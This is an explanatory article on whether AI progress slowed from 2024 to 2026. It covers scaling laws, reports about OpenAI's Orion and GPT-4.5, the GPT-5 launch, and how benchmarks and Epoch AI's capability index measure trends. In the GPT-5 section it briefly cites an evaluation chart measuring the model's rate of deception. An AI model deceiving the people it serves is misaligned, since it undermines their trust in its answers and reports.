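# Perceived AI Slowdown and Measured Benchmark Trends, 2024 to 2026

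## The claims in dispute and how AI progress is measured

The debate over an AI slowdown is about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to improve more slowly in late 2024. That November, the technology news site The Information set off much of the debate with *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, in which Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati wrote that the models behind ChatGPT appeared to be improving more slowly than before. Many users came to a similar view in August 2025, when ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, released GPT-5 and it fell short of their expectations.

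Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of benchmark results had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It dated the acceleration to April 2024, about seven months before the reports of a slowdown.

### How developers build and test models

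Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. This method is particularly well suited to verifiable tasks, such as maths problems and code with tests, because a program can check the answers.

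A reasoning model learns in post-training to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first major one. These models changed how developers allocate computing power, or "compute". Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), a type of arithmetic operation, used to train a model. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task.

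OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows how much inference compute can matter. OpenAI tested its o1 model on the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high school students. GPT-4o, an earlier model without o1's reasoning training, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a consensus answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The same o1 model produced all three results, so the gain from 74% to 93% came entirely from extra computation at the time of answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have generally come more from post-training and inference compute and less from model size alone.

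A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, most often the share of tasks that a model gets right. The frontier at any date is the best score that any released model has reached by then. As Epoch AI points out, models of very different ability can all score 0% on a benchmark that is too hard for them, or 100% on one that is too easy, so a benchmark separates models only when their scores fall between these extremes. Once the leading models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated. OpenAI wrote that by September 2024 leading models did so well on the maths benchmarks MATH and GSM8K that neither benchmark could still tell them apart. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, which makes it hard to follow progress from 2023 to 2026 on any one test.

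### Timeline

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4. It leads Epoch AI's index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview.
- 9 November 2024: News spreads of The Information's report on Orion, OpenAI's next large model. As TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) relates it, employees who tested Orion saw a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
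- 27 February 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-4.5, its largest model to that date. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) identifies it as Orion.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- Around the end of 2025: Epoch AI reports a speedup on its index.
- 16 April 2026: Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures for a speedup and finds strong evidence of one on three.
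- September 2026: With data from the first of the month, Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace at 14 index points a year for reasoning models, against 6 for models without reasoning.

### Four meanings of "slowdown"

People who said AI was slowing down meant at least four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Some meant that additional pretraining compute improved models less than it used to. Scaling laws, the empirical formulas that link a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute, have always implied diminishing returns per extra chip. They predict a roughly steady proportional reduction in error for each *multiple* of compute, so going from 10 units to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. A slowdown in this sense therefore means that the latest tenfold increase helped less than earlier ones did, or less than the formula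 predicted. Developers do make such predictions. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, that the company projects the performance of each larger model from all the models it has trained before.

Others meant that the step from one named version to the next had become smaller. OpenAI's version numbers were once a fair guide to compute. Chen said the name GPT-4.5 fit because the model matched what the company would expect at that point on the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each whole-number generation had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to keep to the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where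 have the really big AI models gone?*. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore different in kind from the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, regardless of its size.

The size of the improvement between versions also depends on how often a company releases models. If a company's best model gains 12 points over two years, customers could see one 12-point step from a single release at the end, or 2-point steps from six releases along the way. The company improves by 6 points a year in both cases.

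"Slowdown" can also mean that users noticed less change. What they notice depends on what they use AI for, because a model can improve a lot at one kind of work and not at all at another. OpenAI had human evaluators compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The evaluators preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some natural-language tasks. Someone who mainly used ChatGPT to reword emails may well have noticed no improvement in autumn 2024.

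Finally, "slowdown" can mean a lower rate of improvement on a fixed scale. Only this version of the claim includes time in its definition. Researchers can test it by plotting the frontier score against release date and checking whether the line has become flatter.

### How returns on pretraining can fall while progress speeds up

The claim that pretraining gains are shrinking is different from the claim that overall progress is slowing, though the two are easily confused. The first can be true without the second. Suppose a developer triples its pretraining compute every year, and each tripling adds less to the model's score than the last. For two years, the developer has no good way to use more compute for post-training. Then it finds one, and every tenfold increase in post-training compute adds 8 points.

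| Year | Pretraining compute (units) | Points from pretraining | Post-training compute (units) | Points from post-training | Total gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 300 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 900 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 3 | 100 | 8 | 11 |

The gain from tripling pretraining compute halves, from 6 points to 3. Anyone inside the company who watched only the pretraining runs would correctly report diminishing gains. Yet the model improves by an average of 5.5 points a year in the first two years and 11.5 in the next two. The new input can grow tenfold a year because it starts so small. Even in year 4, it makes up only about 1% of all compute.

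That also limits the speedup. If both inputs kept growing at these rates, post-training compute would overtake pretraining compute in year 8, and another tenfold increase in post-training compute would then mean multiplying most of the total budget by ten. The choice of years also affects the apparent trend, since someone who compared only years 3 and 4 would see the total fall from 12 to 11 and might call that a slowdown.

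The real case looks broadly similar, going by Epoch AI's estimates in its article on GPT-5. Pretraining most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training them. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new kind of post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining could match the old kind on top of $200 million of pretraining. Epoch AI describes this tenfold saving in pretraining as a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. In September 2025, it expected the fast growth of post-training to last not much more than another year, for the same reason as in the invented case.

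### Acceleration and the choice of scale

In this debate, acceleration means that frontier scores rise faster on a fixed scale in a later period than in an earlier one. The breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend line changes slope. Acceleration differs from a one-off jump, in which a new technique might raise scores once without changing the yearly rate. In its April 2026 tests, Epoch AI allowed for both slope changes and one-off jumps, and judged acceleration against a single straight line fitted to the data from 2023 onward.

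Describing AI progress as a slope assumes that equal distances on the scale represent equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares this with temperature, where one degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the thermometer. Equal differences in AI test scores don't necessarily represent equal improvements, and the same history can produce curves of different shapes on the three scales in common use.

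Percentage points are the most familiar unit for measuring benchmark gains. Suppose that a model's underlying ability rises by one unit a year and that its benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. Over six years, the score might run 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%. The yearly gains would then be 15, 23, 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. A chart of these scores would show a brief speedup followed by a long slowdown, even though ability improved at a constant rate.

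Uneven difficulty adds a second distortion. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard maths problems. If a model's score rises by 20 points, it has solved 60 more problems, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model has become much better at maths in general or has picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to need.

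A fitted ability score is an attempt to undo the S-curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability grows. The method estimates all of these values together from many models' results on many benchmarks. When the results overlap enough, it places two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. This is the main contribution of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index.

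Lewis objects that the even spacing depends on the chosen curve. On a benchmark where α is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis thinks this choice makes little difference to the broad trend, but worries more that people design new benchmarks around the models available at the time, so the way capability is measured changes as the models do.

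The third scale is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals from 10 minutes to 20, then 40, then 80, the gains are 10, 20 and 40 minutes, so a chart in minutes curves upward. Taking the logarithm makes every doubling count the same, so steady doubling gives a straight line, and acceleration means that doublings arrive sooner. Epoch AI took logarithms before it tested METR's figures, which makes the test much stricter.

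Lewis argues against trusting raw minutes as a direct measure of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that single update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly eight between a one-minute task and Opus 4.5.

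Vaintrob nonetheless counts time horizons among the measures with fairly natural units, because they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test. Lewis is more pessimistic and thinks no current scale shows how far apart two models really are, even when it ranks them roughly correctly.

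## Did larger pretraining runs stop paying off?

The argument for a slowdown in late 2024 was roughly that language models had improved mainly through larger pretraining runs, but the newest runs had gained less than developers expected, and usable text for still larger runs was running out. Sparks (2024) stated the conclusion broadly that November in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, writing that an era of "explosive, exponential AI growth" might be coming to an end.

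The claim about earlier progress holds up well through GPT-4. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* says GPT-4 was about ten times the size of the model behind the original ChatGPT, and attributes a significant jump in performance to its size. By mid-2024, the claim had become a poor description of how models improved. The 2025 essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates that GPT-4o and the 2024 Claude Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. It attributes this to higher-quality data late in training and better post-training. So developers already had other ways to improve their models before the reports about Orion.

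### What the scaling law predicts

The belief in larger runs goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They measured each model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next piece of text, and found that loss fell smoothly as training compute grew:

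L = A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. They estimated α at about 0.05 when compute is spent in the most efficient way. Other versions of the law, such as the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, add a floor that the loss can't fall below, however much compute a developer uses. The formula then describes only the reducible error, which is the part of the loss above the floor.

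With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a leading model cost $100 million to train in 2024. Compared with a run of that size, and at constant computing prices, a $1 billion run would cut the reducible error by 11%, a $10 billion run by 21% and a $100 billion run by 29%. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times the original compute.

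Developers accepted these returns because small cuts in error had come with large changes in what models could do. By the same formula, the hundredfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have cut the reducible error by only about a fifth, yet the two models were very different to use.

Kaplan and his co-authors fitted the exponent to models far smaller than GPT-4, so it may not hold at GPT-4's scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats any such law as a local fit whose slope can change from one regime to another. The law also predicts only prediction error, so it can't be used to calculate how much a reduction in error would improve exam scores, let alone usefulness.

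The question about Orion was whether it did worse than this curve predicts for its compute.

### What insiders reported in November 2024

The Information's report on Orion relied on unnamed OpenAI employees, and the Obsolete Newsletter quotes its main passages. In May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Some employees instead found that Orion improved on that model far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One said it was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding. According to the report, Orion might also cost more to run.

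The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a high standard for Orion because that step took about a hundred times more compute, while outside estimates put Orion, released as GPT-4.5, at about ten times GPT-4's compute. A model exactly on the curve would have cut the reducible error by 11%, compared with 21% for GPT-4. Employees would therefore have seen a much smaller improvement even if scaling was working perfectly.

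Bloomberg's account is harder to explain away. In a story republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, two unnamed people said that Orion had missed the performance OpenAI wanted and wasn't as big a step as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was only about ten times larger than GPT-3.5, so the comparison is fairer. They also said that in late summer Orion had fallen short on coding questions that weren't in its training data.

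In the same story, three unnamed people said Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations. One unnamed person said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better on evaluations than the older version, but by less than its size and cost called for. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company was "pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini". OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic pointed to a podcast interview with Amodei.

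Similar accounts from three competing companies are decent evidence that something had disappointed their staff, but much weaker evidence about the scaling curve, because none included an actual or projected score. "Expectations" might have meant a forecast from the scaling law or hopes for a product good enough to be called GPT-5. *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot* (Nusca, 2025) reports, citing two former employees, that OpenAI first intended Orion to be GPT-5. If so, the company was hoping that roughly ten times the compute would bring the kind of improvement expected from a hundredfold increase.

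According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the reporting, unnamed staff said Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. A quarter of a run ten times the size of GPT-4's uses two and a half times GPT-4's compute, so only matching GPT-4 at that point suggests a real shortfall. But the comparison may be unfair to Orion, because the released GPT-4 had been through post-training and a model partway through pretraining has not.

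The most prominent person to speak on record was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling. The Reuters story *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) paraphrases him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In the milder words it quotes directly, he called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

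Sutskever knew the field well, but he left OpenAI in May 2024 and Orion didn't finish its initial training until September, so he knew about the final model only second-hand, if at all. He also had a stake in the answer, as the Obsolete Newsletter points out, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its rivals and stood to gain if scale mattered less. Hu and Tong had three unnamed sources of their own for delays and disappointing results at major laboratories. They list hardware failures and power shortages among the difficulties of large runs, but these can delay a run regardless of how much the extra scale improves the model.

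### How much usable text was left

A shortage of text could make returns fall below the curve, because the formula for compute assumes that data grows along with the model. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula for a dataset fixed at D tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), even an infinitely large model can't get its loss below (D_c/D)^0.095, where D_c is a constant. Doubling the data lowers that limit by about 6%. Without new data, enlarging the model brings smaller and smaller improvements.

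In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues tried to work out when developers would run out of training text. They estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is poor, and they judged that a developer could use 10% to 40% of the total, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. A model still learns something from a second or third pass over the same text, so they assumed that repetition would multiply the usable supply by three to five. This gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

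The largest training datasets at the time had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the size of the whole stock in a little over four years. The paper's median estimate for when this would happen is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

These figures don't fit the idea that text had run out by 2024. A stock of that size would support a training run of about 5×10^28 FLOP, about 2,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The laboratories lacked good data of particular kinds. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI had trained Orion partly on text from GPT-4 and o1, and an employee worried that the new model would end up resembling the old ones. OpenAI set up a "Foundations Team" to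 work on the problem.

Lila Tretikov, head of AI strategy at the investment firm New Enterprise Associates, told Bloomberg that synthetic data can supply quantity but that unique, high-quality datasets still need human guidance. That seems the most defensible form of the data argument for 2024. It implies that data for larger runs would become harder and more expensive to obtain, but not that larger runs would stop improving models.

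### What people concluded at the time

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in March 2022 that "deep learning is hitting a wall", and in April 2024 he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns. The first claim was poorly timed, coming a year before GPT-4, but the second looked much better by November 2024. In December 2023, Understanding AI also guessed that returns to scaling up conventional language models were diminishing, because Google's largest Gemini model was only slightly ahead of GPT-4 on Google's own benchmarks. It expected the laboratories to keep being disappointed as they scaled up.

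Two laboratory heads disputed that progress was levelling off, Altman more confidently than Amodei. Altman wrote, "There is no wall." Amodei said he saw no evidence of levelling off, but he called "scaling laws" a misnomer because they are "empirical regularities" and not laws of the universe. He said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain, and he named a shortage of data among the things that could derail progress. Both men ran companies whose funding depended on continued improvement, so their optimism deserves as much caution as Sutskever's pessimism.

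Even at OpenAI, people who were confident in AI progress weren't always confident in ever-larger pretraining runs. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, asked a conference in October 2024 whether companies would really train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down," he said, in remarks that The Obsolete Newsletter quotes. He proposed letting models think for longer instead. He said that 20 seconds of thinking had improved a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

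The argument for a general slowdown was weakest in assuming that nothing else would make up for smaller gains from pretraining. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months earlier, and Hu and Tong reported that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were working on their own versions of its technique. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank CFG, objected at the time that pretraining is only one part of AI development. The Obsolete Newsletter accepted that returns to pretraining were levelling off but still wouldn't bet against further improvement, though it expected a slower pace.

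### GPT-4.5 against the curve

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 gave outsiders their first chance to check whether larger pretraining runs still paid off. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that the model matched the company's projections. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* also reports him saying that its benchmark gains were comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which contradicts Bloomberg's sources. Chen spoke on the record, but outsiders can't verify his claim about the projections because OpenAI didn't publish them.

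*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tried to test independently whether GPT-4.5 scored as well as its pretraining compute would predict. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because of the close release dates, the essay assumed that the models shared roughly the same training methods and differed mainly in compute. It fitted a line relating their benchmark scores to their pretraining compute, then extended it to GPT-4.5, which it assumed used ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2.5×10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the line.

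This evidence is useful but not decisive. The line comes from another company's models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an estimate. The larger problem is post-training, which a reader of the essay said had become more effective between model generations and possibly more focused on these benchmarks. The reader argued that this makes it very hard to tell what pretraining contributed without access to the pretrained models. Better post-training could have helped GPT-4.5 reach the line even if its pretraining had fallen somewhat short.

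The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation but gives a similar result. In the table that accompanied its late-2025 analysis, Epoch AI puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6, GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-4.5 at 137.2. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was larger than the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (11.4 points against 7.2), but it took two years, during which training methods improved a great deal. The estimates are also very uncertain, with an interval for GPT-4 alone of 114.6 to 132.7. At its release, GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any model without reasoning training. These results are hard to reconcile with a literal plateau, in which extra pretraining adds nothing, but they don't rule out a modest shortfall.

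### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed anyway

By then, the best models had reasoning training. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.3 on the same index ten weeks earlier, about five points above GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.6 when allowed to think at length. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article on the launch, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By the estimates above, GPT-4.5 used at least two and a half times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored lower.

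OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports the scores that most early readers saw. It compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4.5.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
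| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row, and by a wide margin in recall of facts. It solved almost four times as many maths problems as GPT-4o, but the small model solved more than twice as many as GPT-4.5. People who cared about maths or SWE-bench had no reason to pay for the large model. Altman had warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, and OpenAI said at launch that computing costs might keep it from offering the model to developers long term. A month and a half later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

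The comparison with GPT-4o also made the gain from pretraining look smaller than it was. OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4, and the last GPT-4o before the launch was already four points above the original on Epoch AI's index. Anyone who had kept up with the releases saw a gain of about seven points instead of eleven.

GPT-4.5 could therefore match its projections and still be poor value, because the scaling curve relates a model's performance only to its own compute. Customers' satisfaction also depends on what else they can get for the money, and by February 2025 they could get a lot from reasoning models. Interconnects described GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling would continue, but said that scaling pretraining alone would no longer produce the same level of breakthrough.

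A good objection to this defence is that OpenAI did not give the larger model reasoning training and release the result, even though it maintained that the model was a better foundation. Epoch AI has suggested that OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding, and that reasoning training, which needs many experiments, would have been slower and more expensive on a larger model. This is plausible, but Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside the company. OpenAI's choice fits equally well with the possibility that the extra size helped, but too little to be worth the wait.

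### The return to larger runs

For most of 2025, the leading laboratories didn't try another large jump in pretraining. In October, Ord (2025) wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled. He also found reinforcement learning a poor way to turn compute into ability, so he expected less progress from compute than many people did.

A shortage of chips explains part of the stall. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, about 40 times the estimate for GPT-4, would have occupied perhaps half of them for three months, but the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Josh You expected no new run of that size until 2027. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, thought the pause in scaling up pretraining would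 last only until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

A larger pretraining run did not guarantee a better model. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result without good enough algorithms. Grok 4's performance counts against the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which compute makes up for everything else.

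The best sign that larger runs are producing large gains again is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026. Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the model, describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes, expected that larger or better pretraining accounted for much of the gain, both in Mythos and in an OpenAI model codenamed Spud. He guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train. If he is right, a run of that size came about a year earlier than You's forecast. The essay adds that, according to leaked material, Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus.

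The pattern of the gains fits that reading. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that Mythos invents fewer facts and scores dramatically better on memory tests such as SimpleQA, and attributes both to a big new pretrained model. GPT-4.5 had also beaten the reasoning models most clearly on factual recall. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos, sat only about one point above the trend of earlier models on the company's internal version of the capabilities index, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by a commenter under *Over eight months of progress in two*. If new training techniques alone had produced the jump, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have shared in it. A difference in size would explain why it didn't, but so would a decision to keep some techniques for the larger model.

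Larger pretraining runs do not appear to have stopped improving models, and GPT-4.5 was already fairly good evidence that they hadn't. But in 2024 and 2025, a laboratory could usually gain more by spending its next dollar on reasoning training instead. It is still uncertain whether the newest runs improve models as much as the old scaling curve predicts or somewhat less. Settling this would require knowing how much compute a model actually used and what score its developer had projected beforehand. For Mythos, outsiders can only guess at the compute and don't have the projected score.

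## Was GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4?

GPT-4.5 had mostly disappointed people who follow AI closely, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, disappointed a much larger public. Within two weeks, prominent publications were asking whether AI progress had stalled. GPT-5 was only slightly better than the best models of the previous few months, but it improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it came after a shorter gap.

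### What the name promised

Each earlier whole-number version of GPT could do something new. Wildeford's *GPT-5*, an essay by a forecaster written at the model's launch, describes GPT-2 as the first language model to write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 as the first useful one, and GPT-4 as good enough to ace a bar exam and help programmers.

The long wait raised expectations further. According to Epoch AI, many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news summary of the launch, lists the later delays. In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the project was straining OpenAI's supply of computing power. In February 2025, Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap. In April, he postponed GPT-5 again and released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in the meantime.

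Altman also promised that even free users of ChatGPT would get the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). He called the model a significant step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most work. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* reports that he told reporters on a call before the launch that GPT-5 still lacked several things AGI would need, including the ability to keep learning after its release.

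### What went wrong at the launch

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 is a group of models. One answers quickly, another reasons at length first, and a router decides which one gets each question. The router failed for part of launch day, and some questions that needed the reasoning model never reached it. Altman said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. The fault mattered because the quick model was much less of an advance than the reasoning model, as Axios points out.

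Users soon began sharing GPT-5's mistakes. It mislabelled a map of the United States, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes it failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, where the answer is 0.79. Some of these errors may have come from the quick model while the router was down, but users couldn't easily tell because ChatGPT didn't make clear which model had answered.

The charts in the launch video also contained errors. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that a bar for 52.8% was taller than a bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as one for 30.8%. On a chart about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4 because its label was wrong. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* gives the true figure as 16.5%, so the mistake made GPT-5 look more deceptive than it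 was. Altman blamed tired staff who had been working late, and said that the figures in the accompanying blog post were right.

Many users were angriest about losing the older models. OpenAI removed eight of them from ChatGPT without advance notice, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most people. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a user who accepted that GPT-5 was meant to be stronger at complex reasoning and coding but relied on GPT-4o for creative work, "emotional nuance" and roleplay. The day after the removal, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again.

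Even when everything worked, GPT-5 had only a small lead on some tests and none on others. OpenAI reported 74.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days earlier. When Epoch AI ran the benchmark itself, GPT-5 scored below Opus 4.1, according to Wildeford. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, GPT-5 solved 9.9% and xAI's Grok 4 about 16%. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* also gives the cost per task, which was $0.73 for GPT-5 and between $2 and $4 for Grok 4.

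Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton found something similar on tasks that ranged from scientific research to customer service. GPT-5 consistently ranked in the middle of the leading models, but it was faster than the others and good value for money. Those are real merits in a product, but they weren't what people had been waiting more than two years for.

### From a bad launch to a general slowdown

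*Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, Financial Times, 2025) reported that people in Silicon Valley were suddenly asking, "what if this is as good as it gets?" It argued that the formula of more data and more computing power was reaching its limits. Gary Marcus told the newspaper that GPT-5 had been the "central icon of the entire approach of scaling to get to AGI" and that it hadn't worked, and he declared on X that his work was "truly done".

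Other experts in the same article made narrower claims than its headline. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, saw diminishing returns for language models trained purely on text, but no ceiling for deep learning systems trained on video and other kinds of data. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the moment to the collapse of the AI boom in the 1980s. His comparison was about investors losing patience with products that made no money, which can happen while the technology is still improving. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face was describing the size of one release when he said that people had expected "something totally new" and hadn't got it.

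The article also quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, saying that it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on AGI. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the newspaper initially cut the rest of his remark, that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly", and restored it after he complained.

In a guest column for Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), the career coach and consultant Said Kaymakci wrote that GPT-5 revealed a plateau in language models. The publisher noted that the column didn't necessarily reflect its opinion. Kaymakci's main evidence was that users had demanded the old models back and got them. That shows OpenAI misjudged what its customers wanted, but it is weak evidence of a plateau, since at least some of those users preferred GPT-4o for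 its manner and granted that GPT-5 might reason better.

The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, first published on The Conversation on 11 August, suggested that adding a router might be an admission that language models "cannot be improved much further" on the way to AGI. But ChatGPT had accumulated a confusing list of models, and Willison notes that many people never moved off the default. A simpler explanation is that a router spares them the choice and saves the expensive model for questions that need it. OpenAI would have had both reasons to build one whether or not its models were still improving.

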